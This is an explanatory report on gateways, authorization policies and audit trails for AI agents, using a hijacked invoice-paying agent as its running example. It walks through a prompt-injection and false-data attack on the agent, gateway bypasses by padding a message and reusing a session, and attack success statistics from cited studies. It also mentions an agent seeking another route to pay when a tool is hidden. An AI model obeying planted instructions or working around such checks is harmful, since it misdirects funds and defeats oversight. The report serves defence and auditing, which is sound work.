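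This trade-off matters more for some kinds of action than for others. A payment has only a few important fields, so a rule can describe acceptable payments without listing each one, but a computer program has no such fields. While its classifier is on, Claude Code ignores any standing permission to run whatever Python program the agent writes, because that would let the agent do almost anything. Emails are similar. The harm may be in any sentence, so approving a specific email requires reading it.

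In the accounts office, the company does know its suppliers' existing bank accounts in advance. A rule that the agent may pay only those accounts, up to 5,000 euros each time, would allow the 1,250-euro payment without a prompt and stop the 4,200-euro one. When a supplier really changes banks, an employee could phone the supplier on a known number and then update the list. The employee would have few such changes to check, and each would concern the detail that the attacker needs to alter. The rule fails if the agent can edit the list, so the company has to store it where the agent can't change it.

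## What does a gateway check, and how much of that is standardized?

A program has to apply the rule that the accounts agent may pay only known bank accounts, up to 5,000 euros per payment. The agent can't be that program, because a planted instruction may have hijacked it. The payments server could apply the rule, but if another company runs it, the accounts office may be unable to add rules to it. A company with 20 servers would also have to maintain its rules in 20 places. With a gateway, the company can keep its rules in one place and apply them to every call that passes through.

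### Enforcing a decision and making it

Access control systems often split this work between two programs. The policy decision point evaluates the rules and decides whether to allow a request. The policy enforcement point holds the request until that decision is made and lets it continue only if it is allowed. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) takes both terms from XACML, an older policy standard, and from a NIST guide to access control.

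In the accounts office, the gateway would be the enforcement point, and the decision point would be a policy service run by the security staff. The staff could then change the payment limit once for the gateway and any other system that consults that service. But each tool call would depend on an extra network request and a second program that can fail.

### One payment through agentgateway

Agentgateway, an open-source gateway, joined the Agentic AI Foundation in June as its fourth project (Agentic AI Foundation, *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure*, 2026). The agent's client connects to the gateway as if it were a single MCP server, although there may be many servers behind it.

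When the client asks for a list of tools, agentgateway removes the ones this caller may not use, so the model never reads their descriptions. It checks the caller's permissions again when a call arrives. *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* (Jausovec, 2026) explains that the second check provides the security, because a client could still write a call to a hidden tool by hand.

Suppose the agent now sends the order for 1,250 euros. agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails* gives the order of the checks:

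1. Agentgateway validates the client's access token. Later rules can use the token's contents, such as the employee's role.
2. It works out which servers this caller may reach. A condition could exclude the payments server for everyone outside the accounts department.
3. It runs any "guardrail processors" that the company has set up for tool calls. These can read the payee, the account and the amount, and can refuse the call or rewrite it. A processor may be an outside policy service.
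4. It checks whether the caller may use the tool make_payment. The rules at this step can't read the arguments.
5. It sends the call to the payments server.
6. It can run processors on the result too, for example to remove confidential details before the client receives them.

Agentgateway can also write the call and its arguments to a log. The sequence has no separate step for human approval, so a company that wants one has to build it into the policy service in step 3, which could refuse the call until someone approves it.

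At step 5 the gateway needs its own credential for the payments server, because MCP forbids it to forward the client's token. In Jausovec's example, the operator stores a key for a particular server and agentgateway attaches it only to calls for that server, so the mail server never receives the payments key. However, a shared key may not identify the employee or agent behind the call to the payments server. To provide that information, the gateway would have to obtain a new token through token exchange or a similar method.

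The tool rules in step 4 use the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. A company might write:

```yaml
rules:
  - require: 'has(jwt.sub)'
  - allow: 'mcp.tool.name == "make_payment" && "accounts" in jwt.roles'
  - deny: 'mcp.tool.name == "delete_payee"'
```

The caller's token must name a user, and only accounts staff may make payments. If a call matches a "deny" rule, agentgateway always refuses it. Every "require" rule must be true, and if there are any "allow" rules, at least one must match. If there are only "deny" rules, agentgateway allows everything else, including tools that the server's operators add later. Jausovec therefore recommends starting with a short list of permitted tools.

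### Headers, and what happens when they disagree with the message

Until July, a gateway had to open and interpret the whole message to learn which tool an agent was calling. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, reports that many web firewalls could not do this at all, and that in most cases companies never wrote such rules. With the headers from the July revision of MCP, including one for the amount, the order begins like this:

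```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: make_payment
Mcp-Param-Amount: 125000
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

Besides enforcing the 5,000-euro limit, an ordinary web gateway can now cap an agent's payments per minute without reading the message body.

The payments server, however, acts on the body. A malicious client could write 125000 in the header and 900000 in the body, so that the gateway would approve 1,250 euros but the server would pay 9,000. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the header and reject the request if they differ, with status 400 and error code -32020. The server must also reject a request that leaves out a required header. A hijacked model can't create a mismatch by itself, because the client's ordinary code fills in the headers from the arguments.

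The payments server makes the comparison after the gateway has approved the call, so the gateway's rule depends on the server's check. Earlier versions of MCP had no such check, so a client could declare an older version and add any headers it liked. Under the specification, gateways that rely on these headers "should" reject older versions, and Körbächer gives an agentgateway rule that does so. A company that still has older clients could send those clients' traffic through a path that reads the body.

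Encoding can also prevent a rule from matching. Clients must encode header values that contain characters such as "ü", so a rule against payments to "Müller GmbH" won't work unless the gateway decodes the value first.

A gateway that reads the message body can still approve something different from what the server receives. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes two flaws in agentgateway versions before 1.4.0. In the first, the gateway checked only the beginning of a long message against its rules but forwarded all of it. Guan wrote a rule to block certain text, then got that text through by putting a large block of padding in front of it.

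The second flaw involved sessions, which older versions of MCP use to link a client's requests. Guan set up one route that refused all tool calls to a sensitive server, and another that allowed all calls to a different server. A client could open a session on the first route and reuse the session's identifier on the second. Agentgateway then applied the second route's rules but sent the call to the sensitive server. The project rated this flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity.

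Version 1.4.0 fixes the session flaw and no longer presents part of a message as the whole. If a message is too long to inspect, a rule that needs the full body now produces no result. But a "deny" rule that produces no result does not block the call, so operators should write such checks as "allow" or "require" rules.

### AuthZEN: a common question and answer

AuthZEN is the OpenID Foundation's working group on authorization, and people commonly use its name for the interface it completed in January 2026. The interface lets an enforcement point from one supplier consult a decision point from another. For the invoice with the planted instruction, the gateway might send:

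```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "identity", "id": "employee-0194" },
  "action": { "name": "make_payment" },
  "resource": { "type": "bank_account", "id": "(the planted account number)" },
  "context": {
    "agent": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
    "amount_cents": 420000
  }
}
```

The policy service might answer:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": { "reason": "Account not on the supplier list" }
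}
```

If the decision is false, the gateway must stop the payment. If the decision is true, the gateway may let the call through, but it may also refuse if it cannot interpret part of the accompanying context.

AuthZEN fixes the four parts of the question but not what goes into them. One gateway might put the amount in the context and another among the properties of the action, and a policy written for the first would not find the amount in a request from the second. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose to solve this for MCP by having each tool's definition show how to build the question. For make_payment, in the notation of their later post *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, this could be:

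```json
"evaluation": {
  "subject": { "type": "identity", "id": "$token.sub" },
  "action": { "name": "$tool.name" },
  "resource": { "type": "bank_account", "id": "$params.account" },
  "context": {
    "agent": "$token.client_id",
    "amount_cents": "$params.amount_cents"
  }
}
```

The gateway fills in the values from the token and the call. The payments server's developers write this mapping, so the company depends on them to include everything its policy needs. If they leave out the account number, the policy service can't compare it with the supplier list. In July the working group split the proposal into a general framework and a part for MCP, which adds a default mapping for tools that have none. Both are still drafts.

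AuthZEN also has users outside AI. Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* adapts it for the Dutch government. Some agent gateway suppliers have their own interfaces. For step 3 above, agentgateway has ExtMCP, modelled on an interface of Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy (agentgateway, 2026). Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes another for Google's Agent Gateway. A policy service that supports only AuthZEN would need a translating program to work with either.

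### The 5,000-euro limit as a policy

Docker, a company best known for software that runs programs in isolated containers, has an MCP gateway whose rules use the policy language Cedar. Docker's *MCP policy reference* includes a rule that lets an agent approve expenses of up to 500. The accounts office could adapt it:

```
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"payments" &&
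  resource.name == "make_payment" &&
  context has args &&
  context.args has amount_cents &&
  context.args.amount_cents <= 500000
};
```

Docker's gateway refuses any tool call that no rule permits, so it refuses payments over 5,000 euros even though no rule forbids them. It also refuses a call with no amount. If the company instead permitted all payments and added a "forbid" rule for large ones, a call with no amount would get through, because the "forbid" rule would not match. The line that names the server is needed because a tool name alone would match a tool with that name on any server, including a malicious one.

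Both of Monday's payments satisfy this policy. To stop the 4,200-euro one, the company can add the supplier list before the closing bracket:

```
  && context.args has account
  && ["(first supplier's account)", "(second supplier's account)"]
       .contains(context.args.account)
```

The policy still applies to each call separately, so it would allow ten payments of 4,900 euros to the same supplier in one morning. Gazitt and colleagues note that many decision systems store nothing between requests, so a weekly limit would require some program to supply a running total with each request.

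### What each product still decides for itself

A company that replaced Docker's gateway with agentgateway would have to rewrite this policy, because AuthZEN leaves the policy language out of its scope. Agentgateway uses CEL, Liu and colleagues use Rego in their delegation draft, and Envoy's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* expresses tool rules in Envoy's own configuration format. The company would also have to account for different defaults, since with no rules agentgateway allows every tool call and Docker's gateway refuses every one. The Agentic AI Foundation has not settled on one product either. In September it took in a second gateway, Agent Router, which is built on Envoy (*Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF*, 2026).

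Risk labels for tools are slightly closer to a standard because MCP defines four annotations. Docker's policies can use them, but Docker calls them advisory. Other suppliers add their own labels. SecureAuth's *Access Policies*, for example, describes built-in tags for what a tool does. A rule that depends on one of these tags would not work in a gateway that lacks it.

Products also mean different things by approval. In Docker's gateway, a policy can require the user to confirm a call during the session. Each confirmation covers one request, and the gateway refuses the call if it has no way to show the question. McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, proposes a slower process that can involve someone else:

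1. The policy service refuses the payment but indicates that the gateway may request approval.
2. The gateway submits the request and receives a reference number for it.
3. A manager, or an automated system, considers the request, perhaps for days.
4. After approval, the gateway asks the policy service again, and only a new "true" lets the payment through.

The second question in step 4 matters because the rules or the facts may have changed during the wait. The proposal became an official working group draft in June (OpenID Foundation, 2026). By design, it does not specify what the approver sees or how the approver finds waiting requests, so "approved" could mean that the employee clicked a button, that a manager phoned the supplier, or that a program found nothing wrong.

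There is no common list of reasons for refusal. AuthZEN provides a place for a reason but leaves its format to each implementation. The form of a refusal also varies. In the draft for MCP, the agent's client receives a protocol error, according to Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards*. In agentgateway, a tool that the rules deny appears not to exist, while a refusal by a guardrail processor arrives as a tool result marked as an error. The form of the refusal can affect what the agent does next. If the model reads that a payment needs a manager's approval, it can tell the employee, but if the payments tool seems to be missing, it may look for another way to pay.

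Finally, each product handles partial system failures in its own way. According to agentgateway's *Set up MCP guardrails*, the operator can choose whether the gateway refuses a call ("fail closed") or allows it ("fail open") when the policy service does not respond. For payments, failing closed is safer, but it can turn a small delay into an outage. CNOE's *Phase 1 Contracts* (2026), a design document from an open-source project, records such a case with agentgateway. By default, the gateway waited only 200 milliseconds for a policy decision. When many requests reached a policy service that had just started, the gateway refused them with the message "MCP server unavailable". The developers raised the limit to ten seconds.

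### The case for a gateway, and the case against

The main advantage of a gateway is that a company can apply one set of rules to servers it didn't write and can't change. The agents also never need to hold the payments key. One log can record the calls to every server, including the payees and amounts that are missing from the identity provider's records under Enterprise-Managed Authorization.

But the gateway may then hold keys to every server, which makes it an attractive target. For many companies the alternative is worse, because developers paste the same keys into configuration files on their own computers, where an agent may be able to read them. A setup in which each client obtains short-lived tokens for one employee at a time is safer than a gateway, because no single break-in exposes everything. The gap would be smaller if the gateway obtained fresh tokens for each service, although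 an intruder who controlled the gateway could keep requesting them.

If a gateway fails, every agent that depends on it stops too. Companies can reduce this risk by running several copies of the gateway. This has been easier since July, when MCP stopped using a session to tie a client to one copy. Extra copies don't help if the policy they share contains a mistake, or if the policy service is slow, as in CNOE's case.

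A gateway can check only the calls it receives, and messages to local MCP servers on an employee's computer never cross the company's network. Agentgateway and Docker's gateway can run local servers behind the same rules, so configuration can close part of this gap, but someone still has to set up each client to use the gateway. Commands that an agent runs directly on the computer aren't MCP calls, so the gateway doesn't receive them.

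## What must a record of agents' actions contain to be worth auditing?

Three weeks after the agent sent 4,200 euros to the planted account, the supplier complains that the money never arrived. The company's gateway logged the call, so staff can see the amount and the account number. The supplier may also want to know who asked for the payment, whether anyone approved the new account, and whether the company has changed the log since.

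### Logging and auditing

An audit record must contain enough for an outsider to judge the agent's action, along with some evidence that nobody has altered the record. It needs both because auditing lets other people check what happened, including people who do not trust the operator. Operators keep logs mainly to run their own systems and find faults. They choose what to record, what format to use and how long to keep it, and they can usually edit or delete it.

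The accounts office already has plenty of logs. The identity provider recorded that the agent obtained access, the client stored the conversation, and the gateway and the payments server each recorded the call. These records may all be accurate, but they use different names for the agent and share no identifier for the job. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) says that, in general, existing logs, traces and authorization systems each capture one aspect of an action, but no common method connects the user's request with the delegations, the permissions in force and the result.

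### An architecture for linked records

The Internet-Draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, May 2026) proposes a way to link records of what the user intended, who passed authority to whom, what was authorized at the time, and what was done. Its 7 September revision, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

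The architecture works as follows.

1. Each party records its own part. The user's application records prompts and approvals, the agent records its decisions and delegations, and the service records what it carried out.
2. Each request carries an "audit context", which contains an identifier for the whole job, a reference to the event before, and the names of the acting agent and the user. It can travel in a web header or inside an access token.
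3. An auditing service, separate from the agent, converts the records to a common format, signs them and stores them.
4. An auditor collects all the records for a job and compares them.

The service has to record the request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. If a hijacked agent falsely reported that it had paid the supplier's usual account, the payments server's record would show which account it had actually paid.

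Kühlewind and Birkholz define four types of record. For the invoice payment, with the work split between the accounts agent and the payment agent as before, an auditor would want at least these:

| Record | Type | Written by | Content | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-001 | Interaction | Client | The employee asks the agent to pay the week's invoices | – |
| auth-001 | Authorization transition | Authorization server | The employee's approval adds payments:create to payments:read | int-001 |
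| act-001 | Action | Mail server | The accounts agent reads an invoice; hash of its text | int-001 |
| del-001 | Delegation | Accounts agent | The payment agent may use payments:create until 10:00 | act-001 |
| act-002 | Action | Payments server | The payment agent sends 4,200 euros to the planted account | del-001 |

In the draft's format, the last record might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-002",
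  "trace_id": "invoice-run-0412",
  "parent_id": "del-001",
  "timestamp": "(Monday, 09:14)",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "payment-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "employee-0194" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "pay.example",
    "operation": "make_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "account": "(the planted account number)",
      "amount_cents": 420000
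    }
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["employee-0194", "accounts-agent", "payment-agent"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["payments:create"],
    "expires_at": "(Monday, 10:00)"
  }
}
```

The `arguments` field is an addition to the draft's example, which names only the service and the operation and so would look much the same for both of Monday's payments. The draft's field names are placeholders, and a finished standard would have to specify how much of a call to record.

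An auditor could establish from these records that the employee asked for invoices to be paid, that the permission was valid, and that nobody approved this particular account. If the company still has the mail, the auditor could also follow the references from act-002 back to the invoice and find the planted instruction. The references show the order of events but do not prove why the model acted. The agent may have read 30 messages before it delegated the payment, and software can record which texts the model was given more easily than which one changed its behavior.

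The draft is less settled about who should keep the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that accountability requires an independent auditing service, because an agent that keeps its own records cannot give an outsider proof. But the September revision also lets each agent's operator run its own store and exchange records with the agents it deals with. This needs no extra connections, and if the agents belong to different companies, each company would hold a copy of what the other sent. Within the accounts office, though, both agents belong to the same company, so the exchange would add little. The revision acknowledges that letting operators run their own stores requires more trust in them.

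### Detecting changes

A company that keeps its own records might alter them once the supplier complains. A hash chain makes this detectable. Each entry gets a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it:

*h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)*

Here *H* is a function such as SHA-256, for which it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same result. Suppose an administrator changes entry 2 so that the 4,200 euros appear to have gone to the supplier's usual account. With short, invented hashes, the log looks like this:

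| *i* | Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice run starts | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 4,200 euros to the planted account (changed to the usual account) | b05a | 3f92 |
| 3 | 1,250 euros to Example Supplies | e481 | 90d7 |
| 4 | Invoice run ends | 26fc | c83b |

If the administrator changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 3f92 instead of b05a. But the administrator can make the chain consistent again by replacing that hash and all the later ones, which takes a computer an instant. The change is then detectable only if someone else kept the original final hash, 26fc. A hash chain therefore gives outsiders little protection against the company if only the company holds the hashes.

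Suppose the payments server never wrote entry 2. The payment to Example Supplies becomes the second entry, and its hash covers 7c1e. Every hash is correct, and the final hash matches the copy an outsider kept. Numbering the entries would not help, because the server assigns a number only when it writes an entry. To discover the missing payment, the auditor needs a record from another source, such as the bank statement or the payment agent's account of the call.

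This is why the architecture collects records from several parties. Kühlewind and Birkholz list three remaining limits: a hostile service that refuses to record what it did, operators who collude across all the roles, and the alignment of the model behind the agent.

### Transparency services and witnesses

The draft relies on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) to put the final hash outside the company's control. SCITT is an IETF effort that began with records about software and other supplies. In SCITT, a transparency service keeps an append-only log.

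1. The auditing service signs a record, or a hash of it, and submits it.
2. The transparency service checks that the submission meets its rules and adds it to the log.
3. It returns a signed receipt, which proves that the record is in the log.

Receipts can stay small because the service can arrange its hashes in a tree, combining them in pairs until one remains at the top. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular record, a receipt needs only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If the company registers the payment record at 9:15 on Monday, it cannot rewrite that record three weeks later without contradicting the receipt. However, the transparency service doesn't check whether records are true, so the company could still have falsified the record before registering it.

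The draft's other safeguard is attestation of the software that makes the records. An auditor could use it to check that a record came from the approved logging program rather than a modified version. The approved program can still be badly designed and leave out the account number.

A dishonest transparency service might show one version of its log to the company and another to the supplier. Outside witnesses make this harder. Each witness checks that the latest version of the log extends the one it saw before, then signs the hash at the top. The supplier can insist on a hash that several witnesses have signed, so the service would need their cooperation to maintain two versions. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly suggest registering records with several transparency services and checking that they agree.

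The architecture's overview allows a system to use attestation, transparency, both or neither. Elsewhere in the draft, "consequential" records are expected to have both. The draft does not define which records are consequential, so two companies could claim to follow it while giving an auditor very different evidence.

### The formats already in use

Most of what companies collect today comes from tools for finding faults. The closest thing to a shared identifier is W3C Trace Context, a web standard for a header that follows a job from one program to the next:

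```http
traceparent: 00-8f3c2a915be04d67a1c09e72f4b6d835-5d20c7e91a3f4b68-01
```

The long number in the middle identifies the whole job and stays the same from step to step. The shorter one identifies the step that sent the request, and each program replaces it before calling the next. If the agents, the gateway and the payments server all pass the header on, an engineer can find all their log entries for the job with one search. But any program can drop the header or invent a new number, and the header doesn't identify the employee or the permission behind the call.

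OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardizes what programs report about each step. Its conventions for AI systems include names for an agent's tool calls:

```
gen_ai.operation.name    execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name         make_payment
gen_ai.tool.call.id      call-17
```

A company can keep these names when it changes its monitoring supplier, and an auditor has to learn them only once. The call's arguments and result also have fields, but programs leave them out unless the operator opts in, because they may contain confidential data. With the default settings, the two payments would again look alike. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Sampling is sensible for finding a slow server, but an auditor looking for one payment in a thousand needs every trace.

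Kühlewind and Birkholz propose adding fields for identity, delegation and authorization state to Trace Context. They leave open how the new fields should relate to OpenTelemetry. If the two develop separately, companies may have to record each call twice.

The July revision of MCP deprecates Logging, a feature that let a server send the client messages about its own operation, such as a warning that the connection to the bank was slow. Each message had a severity level, from "debug" to "emergency", and the client could ask to receive only the more serious ones. A developer could use these messages to find out why a tool had failed.

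MCP's logging feature had none of the parts an audit trail needs. The server chose what to report, and the messages had no required fields for the user, the agent or the permission. MCP did not require anyone to sign or keep them. A payments server could send 4,200 euros to a new account without sending any log message, because the payment had succeeded and there was no fault to report. OpenTelemetry now serves the same purpose better, so auditors lose nothing when the feature is removed.

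### The AUDIT session

Kühlewind and Birkholz want an IETF working group to turn their architecture into standards. The charter they circulated in May proposes four products: a description of the architecture, standard formats for the records, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth to carry the audit context, and advice on deployment. The group would not write auditing policies or compliance rules, so a standard could define how to record the approval of a payment, but a company or regulator would still decide which payments need approval.

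When they circulated the charter, Kühlewind and Birkholz asked whether the work belonged in the IETF and whether it needed a new group. The request for a session lists six existing groups whose work overlaps with it, including OAuth, WIMSE and SCITT. The case for a new group is that each of these handles one part and none is responsible for joining the parts. According to the IETF's minutes, George Fletcher, who had used the AI model Claude to find and evaluate 32 recent drafts on agents, told the OAuth group in June that audit was "a gap" and asked whether to leave it to another group.

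Sweeney (2026) noted that the charter fits services that use OAuth, but many services still accept API keys or browser cookies. Sweeney asked for guidance on chains with one or more steps that use these older methods. If the payments server reaches the bank with a shared key, the chain of names may end at that step. A standard that ignored such steps would leave out many of the local MCP servers that developers run today.

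The IETF declined Kühlewind's first request for a session on 6 July. The session went ahead in November at the San Francisco meeting, as a "birds of a feather" session, which tests whether there is enough interest and agreement to start a group. According to the IETF's agenda, Kühlewind was to explain the difference between logging and auditing, followed by three use cases:

- Jonathan Rosenberg on individual users
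- Warren Kumari on companies that let agents set up cloud systems
- Nick Steele on auditing audio and text

The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and gave the longest slot, 30 minutes, to an open discussion of the scope and charter. It ended with questions to participants about whether and how to proceed. It is unclear whether they supported a working group, so the architecture remains a proposal by two individuals.

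### What the law requires

Some record-keeping duties already exist, though they do not mention agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers company accounts, and the EU's second payment services directive. They read both as requiring that someone can attribute a transaction, show that it was authorized and audit it. A log entry that reads only "payment executed" would not meet those requirements.

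The EU AI Act sets specific rules on logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system after its sale, and must help the organization using it check how it works. Providers and the organizations that use their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Authorities can demand access to the provider's logs if they give reasons.

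An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's list covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public services. A system that screens job applicants' CVs normally would be. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not require a particular log format, a hash chain or an independent keeper. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. A recruiter could apparently meet the logging duty with an ordinary log that its own administrators can edit.

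These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, partly because the supporting standards were late. Two of these standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft prEN 18229-1, cover logging by AI systems. The European draft also covers transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognizes such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The details of these standards may therefore affect what companies record more than the short text of Article 12 does.

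### How much to record

An auditor would like a record of every prompt, message and result, but the accounts agent reads the whole office's mail, so that record would include a supplier's bank details, a colleague's sick note and anything else in the mailbox. Many of the people whose information appears there have never used the agent and do not know it exists.

They also have no standard way to object. *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has a field for privacy choices. If the employee tells the first agent not to keep a message, that instruction may not reach the second agent or the services that log its calls.

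The common identifier that links the records lets an auditor follow a payment within one company. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that across companies it also shows outsiders roughly how large a job is, how it is organized and which agents took part earlier. This adds to the risk, which Flanagan raised after the San Francisco meeting, that services will combine what they know about a user.

The draft proposes several ways to reduce this exposure:

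- Register only a hash of a conversation and keep the text under the company's control.
- Encrypt sensitive details so that only a particular auditor can read them.
- Use a different identifier at each service where nobody needs to connect the records.
- Replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code when a request leaves the company.

Recording a hash instead of the original text makes the auditor more dependent on the company. If the company holds the only copy of the text, it can delete it and leave the auditor with a hash that nobody can interpret. Sometimes the company must delete the text, because EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Hashes can also reveal short pieces of data. There are only 500,000 possible amounts in whole cents up to 5,000 euros, so a computer could hash them all and find the match almost at once. Adding a long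 random number to the amount before hashing prevents this if the company keeps the number secret, but the company must still be able to give it to the auditor to check the hash.

Complete records are also hard to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse them, which few companies could afford for a disputed invoice, and still had doubts about whether the AI's account was accurate.

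For payments, a company can record much less and still answer the supplier. The employee's instruction, the permission, the account and amount, any approval, and a hash of the invoice would fit on a page. The company could keep the invoice itself with its accounting records, which it has to store for years anyway, and leave out the rest of the mailbox. This works because only a few details of a payment matter. For an agent that writes software or negotiates by email, a record this short might omit the harmful step.

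## What can these standards guarantee, and what can they not?

Good records help the accounts office reconstruct a wrong payment, but the office would rather have prevented it. Whether a standard prevents anything depends on who follows it, so each guarantee says only that a particular attack fails if certain parties do certain things.

### Five guarantees and their conditions

The audience check, for example, limits where a stolen token can be used. If the authorization server names the intended service in each token, and the payments server rejects tokens meant for other services, then a token stolen from the calendar server won't work at the payments server. The thief can still use it at the calendar server until it expires.

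The other guarantees have the same form.

| Guarantee | Condition | Who must get it right | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A read-only agent cannot pay anyone | The authorization server grants only payments:read, and the payments server demands payments:create for every tool that moves money | The authorization server and the payments server's developers | The agent reads every past payment |
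| A copied credential is useless | The issuing system vouches only for the approved program, the program keeps its private key secret, and the payments server checks a fresh signature over the whole request | The issuing system, the agent's program and the payments server | A hijacked agent signs a harmful request itself |
| One administrator can shut an agent out of every service | The identity provider refuses new ID-JAGs, and no service offers another way in | The administrator, the identity provider and every service's authorization server | The agent keeps working until its last token expires, perhaps a day later |
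| The company cannot secretly alter an old log entry | Someone outside the company kept the log's final hash from before the change | The outsider | The entry was false or missing from the start |

One party's mistake can undo several guarantees at once. Model Context Protocol forbids the payments server from forwarding the client's token to the bank. If the server does so anyway, it defeats the audience check. Model Context Protocol warns that the bank's log may also attribute the request to someone other than the payments server, which would mislead anyone who investigates later.

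None of these conditions refers to the language model, so the guarantees hold even when an attacker completely controls what the model writes. For the same reason, the guarantees don't cover whether a permitted call is a good idea.

### The invoice, layer by layer

The order for 4,200 euros reaches the payments server on Monday at 9:14, and every layer works as its designers intended.

| Layer | Question | Answer |
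|---|---|---|
| Token | Is it genuine, current and meant for the payments server? | Yes |
| Identity | Does the call come from the approved program, acting for this employee? | Yes |
| Scope | May this agent create payments? | Yes |
| Gateway | Is the amount within the 5,000-euro limit? | Yes |
| Log | Does the record contain the call, the account and the authority, and does an outsider hold the hash? | Yes |

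The bank then sends the money to the attacker. Nobody stole a token, impersonated an agent or altered a record. The only false statement in the transaction was that the supplier had changed banks, and no layer had information about suppliers' banks.

The gateway could have stopped this payment by checking it against the list of supplier accounts, which the company had confirmed before the invoice arrived. But a dishonest supplier on that list could plant its own account number in a competitor's invoice. If the gateway also checks that the account belongs to the named payee, a hijacked agent can change the payee's name too, so the gateway has to compare the payment with an open purchase order. A real supplier might also bill for goods it never delivered, and only a delivery record would reveal that. MCP, OAuth and AuthZEN can carry the request to a program that holds these facts, but the accounts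 office has to supply the facts.

The attacker may also try to get the list changed. An agent that has read the planted text could tell the employee that the supplier confirmed the new account by phone, and the employee might then update the list. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks on an agent's actions do not stop an attack whose result is misleading text. The gateway would not catch this attack, because the agent misinforms the employee without making a tool call.

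### Why authorization does not stop prompt injection

An authorization check establishes who is calling and what the caller may do, but not why the model made the call, which is the only thing the planted instruction changed.

An attacker may not need to plant an instruction. If the invoice showed the attacker's account number, the agent would pay the attacker while doing exactly what the employee asked. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They planted text that an agent mistakes for reliable data, such as the name of an email's sender. Their agent used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and worked in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Of 108 attacks with false data, 49.1% succeeded, compared with only 0.2% of 935 attacks with planted instructions.

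Defences against planted instructions barely helped against false data. A filter flagged 326 of the instruction attacks but none of the false-data attacks. A second AI model, which compared the agent's actions with the user's request, let 94 of the 108 false-data attacks through because the agent was still carrying out that request. A supplier's claim that its model resists prompt injection may therefore be little evidence of how the model handles false data such as a forged invoice.

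### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported an 81% success rate for newly written attacks, compared with 11% for the best existing ones. These figures are out of date because newer models resist most attacks from that period. Recent studies therefore let attackers adapt to the model they are attacking.

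*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in its final answer. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, so an attacker without that information, such as one who emails invoices to a stranger, would probably succeed less often per attempt.

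But such an attacker can send many invoices. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The lower measured figures suggest that some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

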